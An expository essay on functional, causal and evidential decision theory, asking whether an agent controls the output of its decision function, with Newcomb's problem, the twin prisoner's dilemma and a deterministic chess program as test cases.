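# Does an agent control the output of its own algorithm? Objections and replies

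## The claim and the theories that dispute it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. The usual advice is to maximise expected utility, which means choosing the option with the largest total value after weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Decision theorists largely accept this advice but disagree about which probabilities to use.

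Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) hold that when an agent decides, she sets the output of the mathematical function that her reasoning computes, and that she should consider everything that depends on that output. This may include what an exact copy of her does in another room, or what somebody predicted about her last week. Adherents of two older views, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), object that nobody controls such things by deciding, and some of them doubt that the idea makes sense.

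### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that usually opens this debate, and Robert Nozick brought it to philosophers in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set it up as follows in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, whose earlier forecasts of this kind were right 99% of the time, put the million in box B if and only if the forecast was that the agent would take only box B. The predictor has left, and nothing the agent does now will change what the boxes hold. Dollars stand for utility throughout.

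Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The probability of an outcome may vary from option to option, but the variation that counts is causal rather than merely evidential, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. Let p be the agent's probability that box B is full. Since taking a box neither fills it nor empties it, a causal decision theorist uses the same p for both options:

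- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is.

Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that she performs it. An evidential decision theorist conditions the probability that box B is full on the act, because the act is good evidence of what the predictor foresaw. That probability is 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both.

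- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

(Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the evidential value of one-boxing, but they give the correct $990,000 when they do the same calculation for FDT.) One-boxing would still have the higher evidential value if the predictor were much less than 99% accurate. A predictor equally reliable about one-boxers and two-boxers only needs to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

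A causal decision theorist who knows her own mind knows that she will take both boxes and that the predictor very likely foresaw this, so her p is about 0.01. She therefore values two-boxing at $11,000, as the evidential theorist does. They disagree about one-boxing, the option she will reject, which she values at $10,000 and the evidential theorist values at $990,000. No experiment can settle which of them is right, because each agent gets what she expected from the act she performs. Yudkowsky (2010) observes in *Timeless Decision Theory* that the dispute is over the consequences of decisions that nobody made.

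Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers tend to leave richer but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, grants that almost everyone who takes one box ends up with a million, even in a version where both boxes are transparent. He still calls the choice irrational, because taking both guarantees $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge a decision theory by how well its followers can expect to do. The two sides therefore disagree about the standard as well as the answer, and showing that one-boxers win more will not persuade someone who rejects that standard.

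### What depends on what

Yudkowsky and Soares also favor taking one box, but for a different reason. They think of an agent as implementing a decision function, which maps beliefs, goals and observations to an act. FDT is the view that an agent should choose the output that would lead to the best outcome if every computation of that function produced it. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a good model of the agent's reasoning, so the predictor has, in effect, already run the function once. When the agent imagines her reasoning ending in "one box", she imagines the predictor's model ending there too, and a box that is 99% likely to be full. When she imagines it ending in "both boxes", the box is 99% likely to be empty. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

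EDT gives the same numbers, so a different case is needed to separate the two theories. Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980. A lesion of the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. A standard evidential decision theorist abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A causal decision theorist smokes, and so does an FDT agent. The FDT agent lets the prediction vary with her decision because the predictor worked out where her reasoning would end. The lesion involves no such prediction, so she holds the cancer fixed.

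The story is strained because it requires an agent who does not know her own desires, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise philosophers to give it up. Yudkowsky had earlier described a way to draw the same distinction without assuming FDT, using chewing gum and throat abscesses in place of smoking and cancer. A causal decision theorist who is offered the chance to bind herself well in advance will gladly commit to taking one box, because doing so before the forecast causes the predictor to fill box B. She has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, so even in causal terms a predictor differs from a gene or a lesion.

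Yudkowsky and Soares use the term *subjunctive dependence* for the relation between a function's output and whatever would differ if that output differed. Their example is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same, barring a stray cosmic ray, though neither calculator acts on the other. The displays would still agree if one calculator were on the far side of the universe, built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves. Shared history might explain the agreement between two calculators on Earth, but it can't explain the agreement in this case. On their account, the behaviour of both calculators subjunctively depends on the function that both compute.

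Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays. What she writes depends on the output both causally and subjunctively, because she would write something different if the output were different. A coincidental match between two things is not subjunctive dependence. Suppose her calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If she had bought a green one instead, the calculator in Tokyo would still be pink.

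The best reason to represent the function separately from the machines that compute it is in Yudkowsky's short essay *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Calculators on Mars and Venus are both about to multiply 123 by 456, and an observer knows the exact starting state of each. By the ordinary rules for reasoning about causes, once she knows everything that leads up to two events, and has seen nothing that follows from both, learning about one should give her no further information about the other. Yet if she hears that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, she concludes at once that the one on Venus does too. She had not known the result of the multiplication. Yudkowsky represents that result as a separate item in her model of the world, and both displays depend on it.

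### Setting the act and setting the function

In the formal version, an agent evaluates each option by building a *hypothetical*, a model of how the world would be if she took it, and picks the option whose hypothetical has the highest expected value. CDT, EDT and FDT differ only in how she builds it. An evidential agent conditions on the act: she revises her probabilities as if she had just learned that she performed it. For the other two theories Yudkowsky and Soares borrow an operation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Draw the relevant variables as a graph, with an arrow from each one to whatever depends on it. Then do(X = a) means: set X to a, recalculate everything downstream of X, and leave the rest alone. The causal agent's rule is

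CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[ V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x ]

and the rule for FDT, their equation (4), is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[ V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a) ]

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph, x is what she has observed (the value of OBS), V is the value of the outcome and E is its expectation. The operator argmaxₐ picks the act a that makes the expression largest. For each available act, the FDT agent supposes that her decision procedure, given these beliefs and observations, returns that act, and she works out how good the world would be if it did. She then returns the best act. The underlining shows that FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) is a name, a variable in her model that stands for the output of her procedure. She can reason about it before she knows its value, as one can write "the sum of 6288 and 1048" before doing the addition.

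In the causal agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, her predisposition has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction leads to the contents of box B, and those contents together with the act lead to the outcome. When she sets her act, the change affects the outcome but not the box, which stays full with probability p. In the FDT agent's graph, the output of her decision function replaces the predisposition, and she sets that output. The change follows both arrows, so her act and the prediction change together. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and Soares summarize the difference as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action," using "algorithm" more or less interchangeably with "function".

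| Theory | How the agent supposes an option | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | conditions on the act | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| CDT | sets the act | p × 1,000,000 | p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 |
| FDT | sets the output of her decision function | 990,000 | 11,000 |

The formulas also treat observations differently. A causal agent conditions on what she observes, whereas an FDT agent switches from setting the variable for her procedure's output on the old input to setting the one for its output on the new input. This makes no difference when the box is opaque, but it does when she can see the result of the prediction.

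Equation (4) takes the graph as given. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but as of 2017 nobody had an equivalent method for inferring the arrow from a function to a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In Newcomb's problem, the arrow comes from the description of the case, and the algebra can't justify it to a reader who thinks it doesn't belong there.

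### Where the idea came from

Leslie (1991) had already written of "quasi-causing" whatever one's exact double does in another part of the universe. The computer scientist Gary Drescher treated the idea more fully in *Good and Real* (2006), which defends the view that people really make choices even if they are fully determined. His talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) gives an example. Suppose determinism is true, and define a property that the universe had a billion years ago if and only if the laws of physics lead from its state then to Drescher's right hand being up now. If he wants the universe to have had that property, he only has to raise his hand. Raising it neither changes nor causes the past, but he argues that he has as much choice about the property as about his hand. He concludes that people have a choice about some things their actions cannot cause, and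 he applies this to the million in box B. He described the book's theory as a modified evidentialism, and looked to Yudkowsky and others for something more rigorous.

In August of the same year, Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, framed the question in terms of programs. He asked what follows if S, the program that makes an agent's decisions, returns Y instead of Z on input X. Any program that calls S receives Y, which Dai called a computational consequence. A program that calls a different routine that always gives the same answer as S must also run differently, which he called a logical consequence. He treated the physical universe as another program that contains S. This proposal led to updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of views on which an agent picks the policy that looks best from her prior, before she takes her observations into account.

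Yudkowsky's *Ingredients* followed within the week. He summarized his theory as an instruction: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". His long 2010 manuscript developed this into timeless decision theory, which FDT later replaced. Yudkowsky and Soares named FDT and gave its equations in 2017, and Levinstein and Soares (2020) argued for it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

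### The claim, and where its critics attack it

The wording of the claim became stronger over time. In 2009 Yudkowsky told the agent to choose *as though* controlling the output of her computation. Levinstein and Soares drop the "as though" in *Cheating Death in Damascus* and write, "You have control over your algorithm", on the ground that you are free to choose either way. They infer that you also control the algorithm of a psychological twin, because it is the same algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares had been more cautious. They compared hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper and declined to say what sort of thing a computation is. One could perhaps follow their equation and stay neutral about control, but the usual justification for following it, that the prediction depends on what the agent decides, relies on something close to the stronger claim.

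The disputed claim is that an agent who is deciding controls the output of her decision function on her current input, and thereby controls whatever subjunctively depends on that output, whether or not there is a causal link. This *subjunctive control* does not require any signal to travel back in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that their agent believes in no such signal. Nor does it let the agent pick which function she has. She holds her function fixed and asks what would be so if "this very decision process produced a different conclusion".

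Causal decision theorists typically object to the word "control". They say that controlling something means being able to affect it causally by what one does. By the time the agent deliberates, the predictor has already filled box B or left it empty. Her decision may be excellent evidence of what the box contains, as a barometer reading is of the weather, but it can't affect the contents.

A critic who drops that point can still object that functions have their outputs necessarily. If the agent's decision function returns "one box" on her present input, it returns "one box" on that input in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336 in every possible world. The FDT agent's hypothetical for the option she rejects is therefore a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause could not have been true. The critic argues that supposing such a thing makes no sense, or that nothing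 determines what would follow from it. FDT's developers have been open about this problem. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, starts from it, and Yudkowsky attributed "nearly all the confusion in Newcomblike problems" to it.

Other critics object to the phrase "her decision function". An agent is a physical thing, and a physical thing may compute more than one function. Someone who takes only box B might be computing a general rule for getting rich, a narrow rule about boxes, or a rule that includes her private dislike of clutter. All of these yield the same act today, but they differ in who else is computing them, and so in how far her control reaches. These critics argue that if no fact settles which function is hers, no fact settles what she controls. Levinstein and Soares concede that FDT needs an account of when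 two algorithms are similar enough to count, and that nobody yet has a full one. FDT needs this account even for Newcomb's problem, where a predictor who is right 99% of the time may well be running only a decent approximation of the agent.

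## Can a prisoner control what her exact copy does?

If the other party is an exact copy of the agent, there is no question whether the two are similar enough. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT with a prisoner's dilemma between two such copies, whom they call psychological twins. An agent and her twin must each cooperate or defect, in separate rooms and without communicating. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs are as follows, and her twin's mirror them.

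| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

A causal decision theorist defects for the same reason she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She can't affect her twin's choice, so she expects to do better by defecting, whatever probability she gives to her twin's cooperating. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves her $1,000 alone. The expected payoff from defecting is therefore $1,000 higher than from cooperating. One way to predict what someone will do is to watch a replica of her in a replica of her situation. The other prisoner is a rough replica of the agent, and it doesn't matter which of them chooses first, as long as the agent can't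 affect the other's choice. Lewis himself would defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", even if they were certain to decide alike.

An FDT agent cooperates. As she sees it, she and her twin are following a single course of reasoning, and she must decide how it should end. They each get $1,000,000 if it ends in cooperation and $1,000 if it ends in defection. An evidential decision theorist also cooperates, because her cooperating would be evidence that her twin does too.

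### From her own act to her twin's

Levinstein and Soares compress their argument into a single sentence of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. The agent controls whether she cooperates or defects.
2. Her act is the output of her decision function on her present input.
3. So she controls what that function outputs on that input.
4. Her twin computes the same function on the same input.
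5. So she controls the output of her twin's function, and thereby what her twin does.

Someone who thinks that determined agents control nothing will reject step 1, but causal decision theorists normally grant it. They object to the word "is" in step 2. The agent's act is a particular event, a hand pressing a button in one room at one time, whereas the output of a function is something many events can share, as many displays can show 7336. Philosophers call the particular event a *token* and what such events share a *type*. If the word "noon" appears twice on a page, there are two tokens of one type, and crossing out one doesn't change the other. On this view the agent controls one token of cooperating. Her twin's act may be another token of the same type, but it doesn't follow that she controls it.

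A defender of FDT can reply that the agent settles her act by reasoning, and that the same reasoning settles what her twin does. Crossing out a word is different because it changes the output after the reasoning is over, like painting over a calculator's display. The paint doesn't affect the calculation, so nobody expects the other calculator's display to change too.

This deals with the crossed-out word but doesn't answer the objection. A calculator's working determines what its display shows, but few people would say that it determines what 6288 + 1048 equals. The defender has to argue that deliberating differs from adding in this respect, and the causal theorist can insist that each twin does her own deliberating.

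### Does control follow logical equivalence?

Perhaps the defender can avoid types and tokens by appealing to the general principle that if an agent controls whether A is true, and knows that A and B are logically equivalent, then she controls whether B is true.

As it stands, the principle is too strong. A robot could be programmed to raise its arm if the thousandth digit of pi is even and keep it down otherwise, and could have an accurate description of its own program. It is a matter of logic that its function returns "raise" if and only if the digit is even. If the robot controls the output of its function, the principle implies that it also controls a digit of pi.

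The defender would naturally reply that the robot's output depends on the digit, not the other way round. Subjunctive dependence, unlike logical equivalence, has a direction, so control over an output should extend only to what depends on that output. This seems right, though it commits her to an order of dependence among mathematical facts. It also makes control more plausible in the twins' case than in the robot's. The twin's function and the agent's share a single output, so neither output comes first in that order, and control doesn't have to pass from one thing to another.

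But that only justifies the step from the agent's function to her twin's. The earlier step, from her act to her function's output, isn't a logical equivalence, because she might have a seizure and hit the wrong button. Her act matches the output only if she computes the function correctly, and a condition like this can fail just when someone tries to rely on it. As long as a barometer is working, its needle falls if and only if the pressure falls. But a child who pushes the needle down stops the barometer from working and has no control over the pressure.

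So the answer depends largely on whether the proviso would still hold if the agent chose differently. Functional decision theorists say that if she had defected, she would still have been computing her function correctly, and it would have returned "defect" in both rooms. Causal decision theorists hold the twin's choice fixed, so if she had defected, her choice would have differed from her twin's. Both sides agree that the twins' choices do in fact match, but they can't determine by logic alone which supposition to use.

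### Holding the other prisoner's choice fixed

Lewis's case for defecting relies on the same supposition. The agent is $1,000 better off if she defects, whatever her twin does, so defecting *dominates* cooperating.

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, tests this argument by replacing the twin with an actor, who watches which button the agent is about to press and nearly always succeeds in pressing the same one. The payoff table is unchanged, so defecting still gives the agent a better outcome in each column. Yet she would be foolish to defect, since that would almost certainly cause the actor to defect too. Causal decision theorists agree about the actor. Dominance is a good guide only where the other party's choice is independent of the agent's, and they take the relevant independence to be causal, a condition that the twin's choice meets and the actor's doesn't.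 Leslie thinks the twin's choice is still tied to the agent's closely enough to undermine the argument.

Game theorists have argued over the same point under the name "Identicality Assumption". The economist Giacomo Bonanno reviews their debate in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, starting from a modest definition on which a choice is rational if it is optimal given the agent's preferences and beliefs. If a player believes that the other will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects, it is rational for her to cooperate, so a critic has to object to the belief. Bonanno observes that the usual principles of coherent belief revision don't exclude it, because they put no general limits on what a player thinks would happen if she acted differently.

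Critics therefore add a condition that when a player supposes she chooses differently, she must not change which choices by her opponent she considers possible. They defend it on the grounds that neither player's choice can influence the other's. That is true of the twins, but an agent can accept it and still expect her twin to match her choice. The condition accurately describes how a causal decision theorist supposes a different act, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to do the same.

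The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related objection. A causal decision theorist who is 99% sure that her twin will defect values cooperating at $10,000, even though she knows that if she cooperates, she will almost certainly collect a million. Carlsmith thinks it is absurd to base her choice on an amount she doesn't expect to receive. She can answer that the figure measures what cooperating would achieve given what her twin is probably doing, not what she should expect to find after cooperating.

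### Mirrors and whiteboards

In Leslie's own example, he walks across a plain and comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror, but when he reaches out he touches flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and a double on the far side does whatever he does. When he kills a bird with a stone, his double kills one too.

John Leslie concedes that he doesn't throw his double's stone as well as his own. If snakes crept up on them, each would run because of his own fear. But Leslie says he can *ensure* that his double throws a stone, simply by throwing one himself. He means that if he were to throw, his double would throw too, and he takes this to be a fact about the double, beyond the excellent evidence his throw would provide. He calls the relation quasi-causation. Unlike causation, it runs both ways, and a slower replica can even quasi-cause what a faster one has already done.

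The prisoner's influence over her copy also does not extend to whatever made them alike. If a gene disposes people both to smoke and to develop a disease, a smoker may quasi-cause her identical twin to smoke, but not to have the gene or the disease. FDT agents make much the same distinction when they smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

A causal theorist denies Leslie's claim that his double would throw if he did. She supposes that Leslie throws while everything beyond the mirror stays the same. The story makes her supposition feel strange, which may be all Leslie intended, since he thought the subject needed vivid stories more than new terms.

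In Carlsmith's version, two copies of a deterministic AI system are light-years apart and receive exactly the same inputs, including a whiteboard and some markers. If one copy wants certain words to appear on the distant board, it only has to write them on its own. It will fail to make the boards differ, even if it is offered ten million dollars to do so. Carlsmith concludes that each copy controls what the other writes, and that neither can reach an outcome in which one cooperates and the other defects.

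A causal theorist can accept all these facts. She will say that the system learns what is on the distant board by looking at its own. The failed attempt to make the boards differ also counts partly against Carlsmith, because a person who controls a whiteboard can usually write on it or correct it without doing the same to other boards. Neither system can do this with its copy's board.

If a prisoner controls her exact copy, the copy also controls her. Both could have control because they always act alike, so neither can override the other. The idea sounds paradoxical because two people who grab one steering wheel may pull in opposite directions, and then at most one gets her way. Leslie gives the example of an election in which all the Democrats are exactly alike. Each would be responsible for the party's entire vote, and none could plead that she was only one among millions. The party would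 gain no votes, though, because they would all be responsible for the same ones. Likewise, each prisoner can be responsible for both acts, even though there are only two acts.

### One agent in two rooms

Soares removes the paradox differently. In reply to Carlsmith, he argues that when several physical systems are running exactly the same mind, "you" refers to all of them, and there is no further fact about which one is really you. On this view, one agent is writing on both whiteboards, rather than controlling the far one from a distance.

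Soares is more guarded about people who are not exact copies. In his view, when two players work through the same simple game and reach the same answer, the calculation they share governs both of them, and neither player controls the other. When Carlsmith asked whether Soares didn't control the output of his own algorithm, Soares replied that the algorithm controls his output. This is hard to reconcile with the argument he and Levinstein gave, in which the agent controls her twin's algorithm by controlling her own. Carlsmith found the revised way of talking coherent but suspected that the disagreement was partly about how best to use the word "you".

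The revision also makes it unclear why the agent, if she is in both rooms, should care only about the winnings in one of them. Suppose she values both prisoners' winnings equally. Their combined winnings are $2,000,000 if both cooperate, $1,001,000 if only one does, and $2,000 if neither does. Cooperation now dominates, and a causal decision theorist will choose it without any theory of functions. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that one can build agents that cooperate with their twins by making them care about each other, without changing their decision theory. He still thinks that a selfish twin should defect.

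FDT is supposed to recommend cooperation to the selfish twin as well. Its defenders therefore need an agent who decides what both prisoners do but wants money only for herself. This is coherent, since each prisoner can reason that *she* will get a million if their shared reasoning leads to cooperation. But readers who feel sure that the twins should cooperate may be adding the two payoffs together without noticing.

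### Correlation without control

An evidential decision theorist may wonder why anyone needs to talk about control. Let q be the probability that the twin chooses the same act as the agent, whichever act that is.

- Cooperate: q × 1,000,000
- Defect: q × 1,000 + (1 − q) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − q × 1,000,000

Cooperating has the higher value when 2,000,000 × q is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when q exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. At q = 0.6, cooperating is worth $600,000 and defecting $401,000. If the twin is more likely to match one act than the other, the average of the two probabilities must exceed 0.5005. Lewis gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. Leslie, who counts minutes of freedom instead of dollars, notes that if defecting added only one minute to a million, the threshold would be 0.5000005.

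The calculation does not refer to functions or copies. A stranger whose choices matched the agent's 60% of the time, for no known reason, would justify cooperating as well as a slightly unreliable twin would. On this view, correlation alone justifies cooperating, and the claim that the agent controls her twin adds nothing.

Some of FDT's allies come close to agreeing. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* is a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and two philosophers, Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead, from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Beckstead asked how to estimate how many extra votes a candidate gets when one person decides to vote. Abram Demski, a researcher at the institute, gave what he called "the EDT answer", which is to ask how strongly the person's decision correlates with other people's. He added that one should first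 set aside some of what one knows, which usually makes the correlation much stronger. If an agent has to use correlation to work out how far her control extends, an evidentialist can fairly ask what the idea of control adds.

Yudkowsky and Soares would look for FDT's contribution in other cases. They admit that cooperating with a twin is not a new answer, and they value FDT's way of reaching it because it doesn't also commit them to giving up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. The twin prisoner's dilemma is therefore at most a reason to prefer FDT to CDT, and no reason to prefer it to EDT.

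### "I am an algorithm"

In the same exchange, Scott Garrabrant, another of the institute's researchers, classified decision theories by three choices: whether the agent thinks of herself as an algorithm or as a physical object, whether she evaluates options causally or evidentially, and whether she sets aside what she has observed. He thought FDT was mainly about the first choice, and that most decision theorists had never really considered calling themselves algorithms. Demski added that an agent can't change her whole algorithm, but she can act as if she controlled all its instances and not just one.

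Lewis had considered something close to this. His replicas included a pattern of bits in a computer and beads on an abacus, and he would still have taken the thousand. But he described them as replicas *of him*, whose choices were good evidence about his own. He apparently didn't consider that his choice might settle theirs because, for the purposes of the decision, he was all of them at once.

If Garrabrant has located the disagreement correctly, comparing winnings won't resolve it. FDT twins leave with a million dollars each and CDT twins with a thousand, but the two cases differ in what happens in both rooms. The comparison is fair if one agent acts in both. If each prisoner acts only in her own room, the FDT prisoner is richer because her partner cooperated, and she would have made another $1,000 by defecting against that same partner. Giving the FDT and CDT prisoners the same partner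 wouldn't correct for this, because at least one of them would no longer be facing her twin. Anyone who takes the million as proof that FDT is better has already assumed that the agent acts in both rooms.

As a parody of this view, suppose "genetic decision theorists" hold that an agent is whatever shares her genes, so that identical twins are a single agent. Identical twins who both accept this will cooperate and get a million each, which is more than a pair of causal decision theorists would get. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that identical twins are one agent. The obvious reply is that identical twins often choose differently, so a genetic decision theorist whose twin didn't share her theory would soon lose money, whereas exact copies of an algorithm always agree when given the same input. This is a real advantage over the genetic theory. But a causal decision theorist also predicts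 that exact copies will agree, and she defects anyway, since that prediction can be accurate without her being the copy.

*stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, urges FDT's defenders to argue for such claims openly. Its main example is blackmail, but its reasoning also applies to the prisoner and her copy. Because cooperators do better, even a causal decision theorist has a reason to commit to cooperating before anyone copies her, just as she would commit to taking one box before the forecast. But if a prisoner already has a twin and never thought about the matter before, the fact that cooperators do better gives her no such reason unless she also believes something further about what she is or what depends on her.

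One commenter objected that this confuses a method of calculation with a description of reality. People who use probabilities needn't believe in branching universes, and a causal decision theorist in a deterministic world also considers acts that the past has ruled out. On this reply, an FDT agent can vary both rooms in her hypothetical without believing that she is in both. That may be right, but a causal decision theorist who varies only one room will want to know why she should switch, and she already knows about the million dollars, so mentioning it again won't give her a new reason. Schwarz thinks that neither side can prove the other wrong from premises that both accept.

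## Can a deterministic chess program choose its move?

The argument that a prisoner controls her exact copy assumes that she controls her own act. Causal decision theorists normally grant this, but many philosophers deny that anyone controls what she does if the past and the laws of nature already settle it, and the acts of two copies who are certain to act alike seem to be settled in this way. The assumption therefore needs a defence, and whether her control extends to the copy depends partly on which defence we choose.

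A chess program is a convenient test case because we know how it chooses a move. In the usual design, as the computer scientist John McCarthy (2000) describes it, the program lists the available moves, scores each one, and plays the one with the highest score. Suppose it scores a knight move at 0.7, castling at 0.3, and every other move lower than both, so it plays the knight move. If someone restarts it from the same state, it will make the same move again. Could it have castled?

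### No choice about arithmetic

The best-known case for answering no is the consequence argument, which owes its standard form to the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. If determinism is true, whatever a person does follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world long before her birth. She has no choice about either, so she has no choice about what follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* gives his formal version. "N p" means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. "□ p" means that p is logically necessary, and the arrow means "if … then". Van Inwagen relied on two rules:

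- Alpha: from □ p, infer N p.
- Beta: from N p and N (p → q), infer N q.

Let H describe the world in the remote past, L the laws, and P any truth, such as that the program moves its knight. Determinism implies □ (H → (L → P)), so N (H → (L → P)) follows by Alpha. Nobody has a choice about H, so N (L → P) follows by Beta. Nobody has a choice about L either, so N P follows by Beta again.

A critic of subjunctive control can appeal to mathematics instead of the remote past. Here f is the program's decision function and x is the board position.

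1. □ (f(x) = "knight"), because this is a mathematical truth.
2. N (f(x) = "knight"), by Alpha.
3. N (f(x) = "knight" → the program plays the knight), because the program has no choice about what it computes.
4. N (the program plays the knight), by Beta.

Here N has to mean that the program itself has no choice, because its programmers did have a choice. This version doesn't rely on the remote past, and it doesn't even need deterministic laws, provided the machine computes f correctly.

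Compatibilists, who hold that an agent can act freely and have control even if everything she does is determined, usually look for the mistake in Beta or in a premise like line 3. A functional decision theorist believes that an agent controls the output of her decision function, so she must reject an earlier step, line 2, and with it Alpha, a rule that almost everyone else in the debate accepts. Both can conclude that the program has a choice about its move. But the compatibilist can do so without giving the program a choice about f(x), and that choice is what would connect the program to a copy.

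Beta is invalid. Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that Alpha and Beta together imply that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about "p and q". Hausmann's *How to Make Beta Better* (2025) gives the short proof. It is a logical truth that p → (q → (p and q)), so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it, and applying Beta twice, first with p and then with q, shows that nobody has a choice about "p and q". McKay and Johnson's counterexample is someone who doesn't toss a coin but could have. She has no choice about the coin's not falling heads, because she can't make it fall heads, and the same is true of tails. But she has a choice about whether it falls neither way, since she could have tossed it. The proof applies Alpha only to a trivial logical truth, which even a functional decision theorist can accept, so Beta must be the invalid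 rule.

*Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) partly defends the rule. The counterexample works only on one reading of "no choice about", and only if there doesn't have to be a fact about which way an untossed coin would have fallen.

Van Inwagen conceded the point and changed the operator. He now calls a truth *untouchable* if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they did it, that truth might be false. Someone who can toss a coin can do something such that the coin might fall heads, so "the coin does not fall heads" is not untouchable and the counterexample fails. Hausmann proves that the revised rule follows from standard principles about counterfactuals, which are conditionals about what would have happened if things had been different.

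The computational argument also still works after the repair. Let M be the claim that the machine computes f correctly on x. Because f(x) = "knight" is necessary, M guarantees the knight move, so if M is untouchable, the move is too. The compatibilist must therefore deny that M is untouchable. She has to say that the program was able to castle, and that if it had castled, it would not have computed f correctly. She must first explain what "able" means here.

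### What "could have castled" might mean

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, start with a case in which the philosopher J. L. Austin misses a short putt and insists that he could have holed it. They take him to mean that he holes it in at least one of a range of possible worlds much like the actual one. The range can't be so wide that it includes worlds where a hopeless golfer has had years of lessons, because then even a hopeless golfer would count as able to hole the putt. But they see no good reason to narrow it to worlds exactly like ours up to the moment of the putt.

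On this account, the chess program could have castled if it castles in some sufficiently similar world, perhaps one where a black bishop stands a square further off and castling scores 0.8. A program whose author forgot to include castling castles in none of these worlds. Rerunning the original program from the same state would be a poor test of this difference. Taylor and Dennett themselves stress that a restarted computer will play out exactly the same series of games. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes this passage and replies that "I could have done otherwise" now means that I could have if the past had been slightly different. That seems a fair description of the account, and an incompatibilist will say that the account changes the subject.

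McCarthy's 2000 paper defines "can" more mechanically. It treats the world as a system of connected machines. A machine can bring about a result if some sequence of outside signals, replacing the machine's own output, would bring it about. In his example, three simple machines all start in state 0. The first sends the signal 2, which moves the second to state 2, and from there the second machine's state can only rise. If the first had sent 1, the second would have gone to state 1. So the first machine can put the second in state 1, but it won't. McCarthy thought this was roughly the right notion for a robot that decides by reasoning, because the robot has not yet computed which signal it will send.

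Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* explains "could" as a label that a decision algorithm gives to outcomes during its search. In his example, a person who rescues a toddler from a burning orphanage thinks she could have decided not to, because her decision algorithm labelled that outcome as reachable. The chess program's list of legal moves likewise marks which moves are reachable. Castling was an option because the search considered it and the program would have castled if castling had scored highest. Drescher gives a similar account in *Good and Real*, where a machine makes a choice if it selects an action for the sake of its expected consequences, however mechanically it does so.

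McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes a deterministic agent's choice using two theories. The first lists the result of each available action but leaves open which action will occur. For example, "greedy John" will have $2 million if he performs the first action and $1 million if he performs the second. The second theory adds that John does whatever leads to the situation he prefers, which implies that he performs the first action. John is fully determined, yet he uses the first theory to work out what to do. McCarthy says a program that looks up each position in a table doesn't have this sort of free will, even if it always makes the same moves as a program that compares its options.

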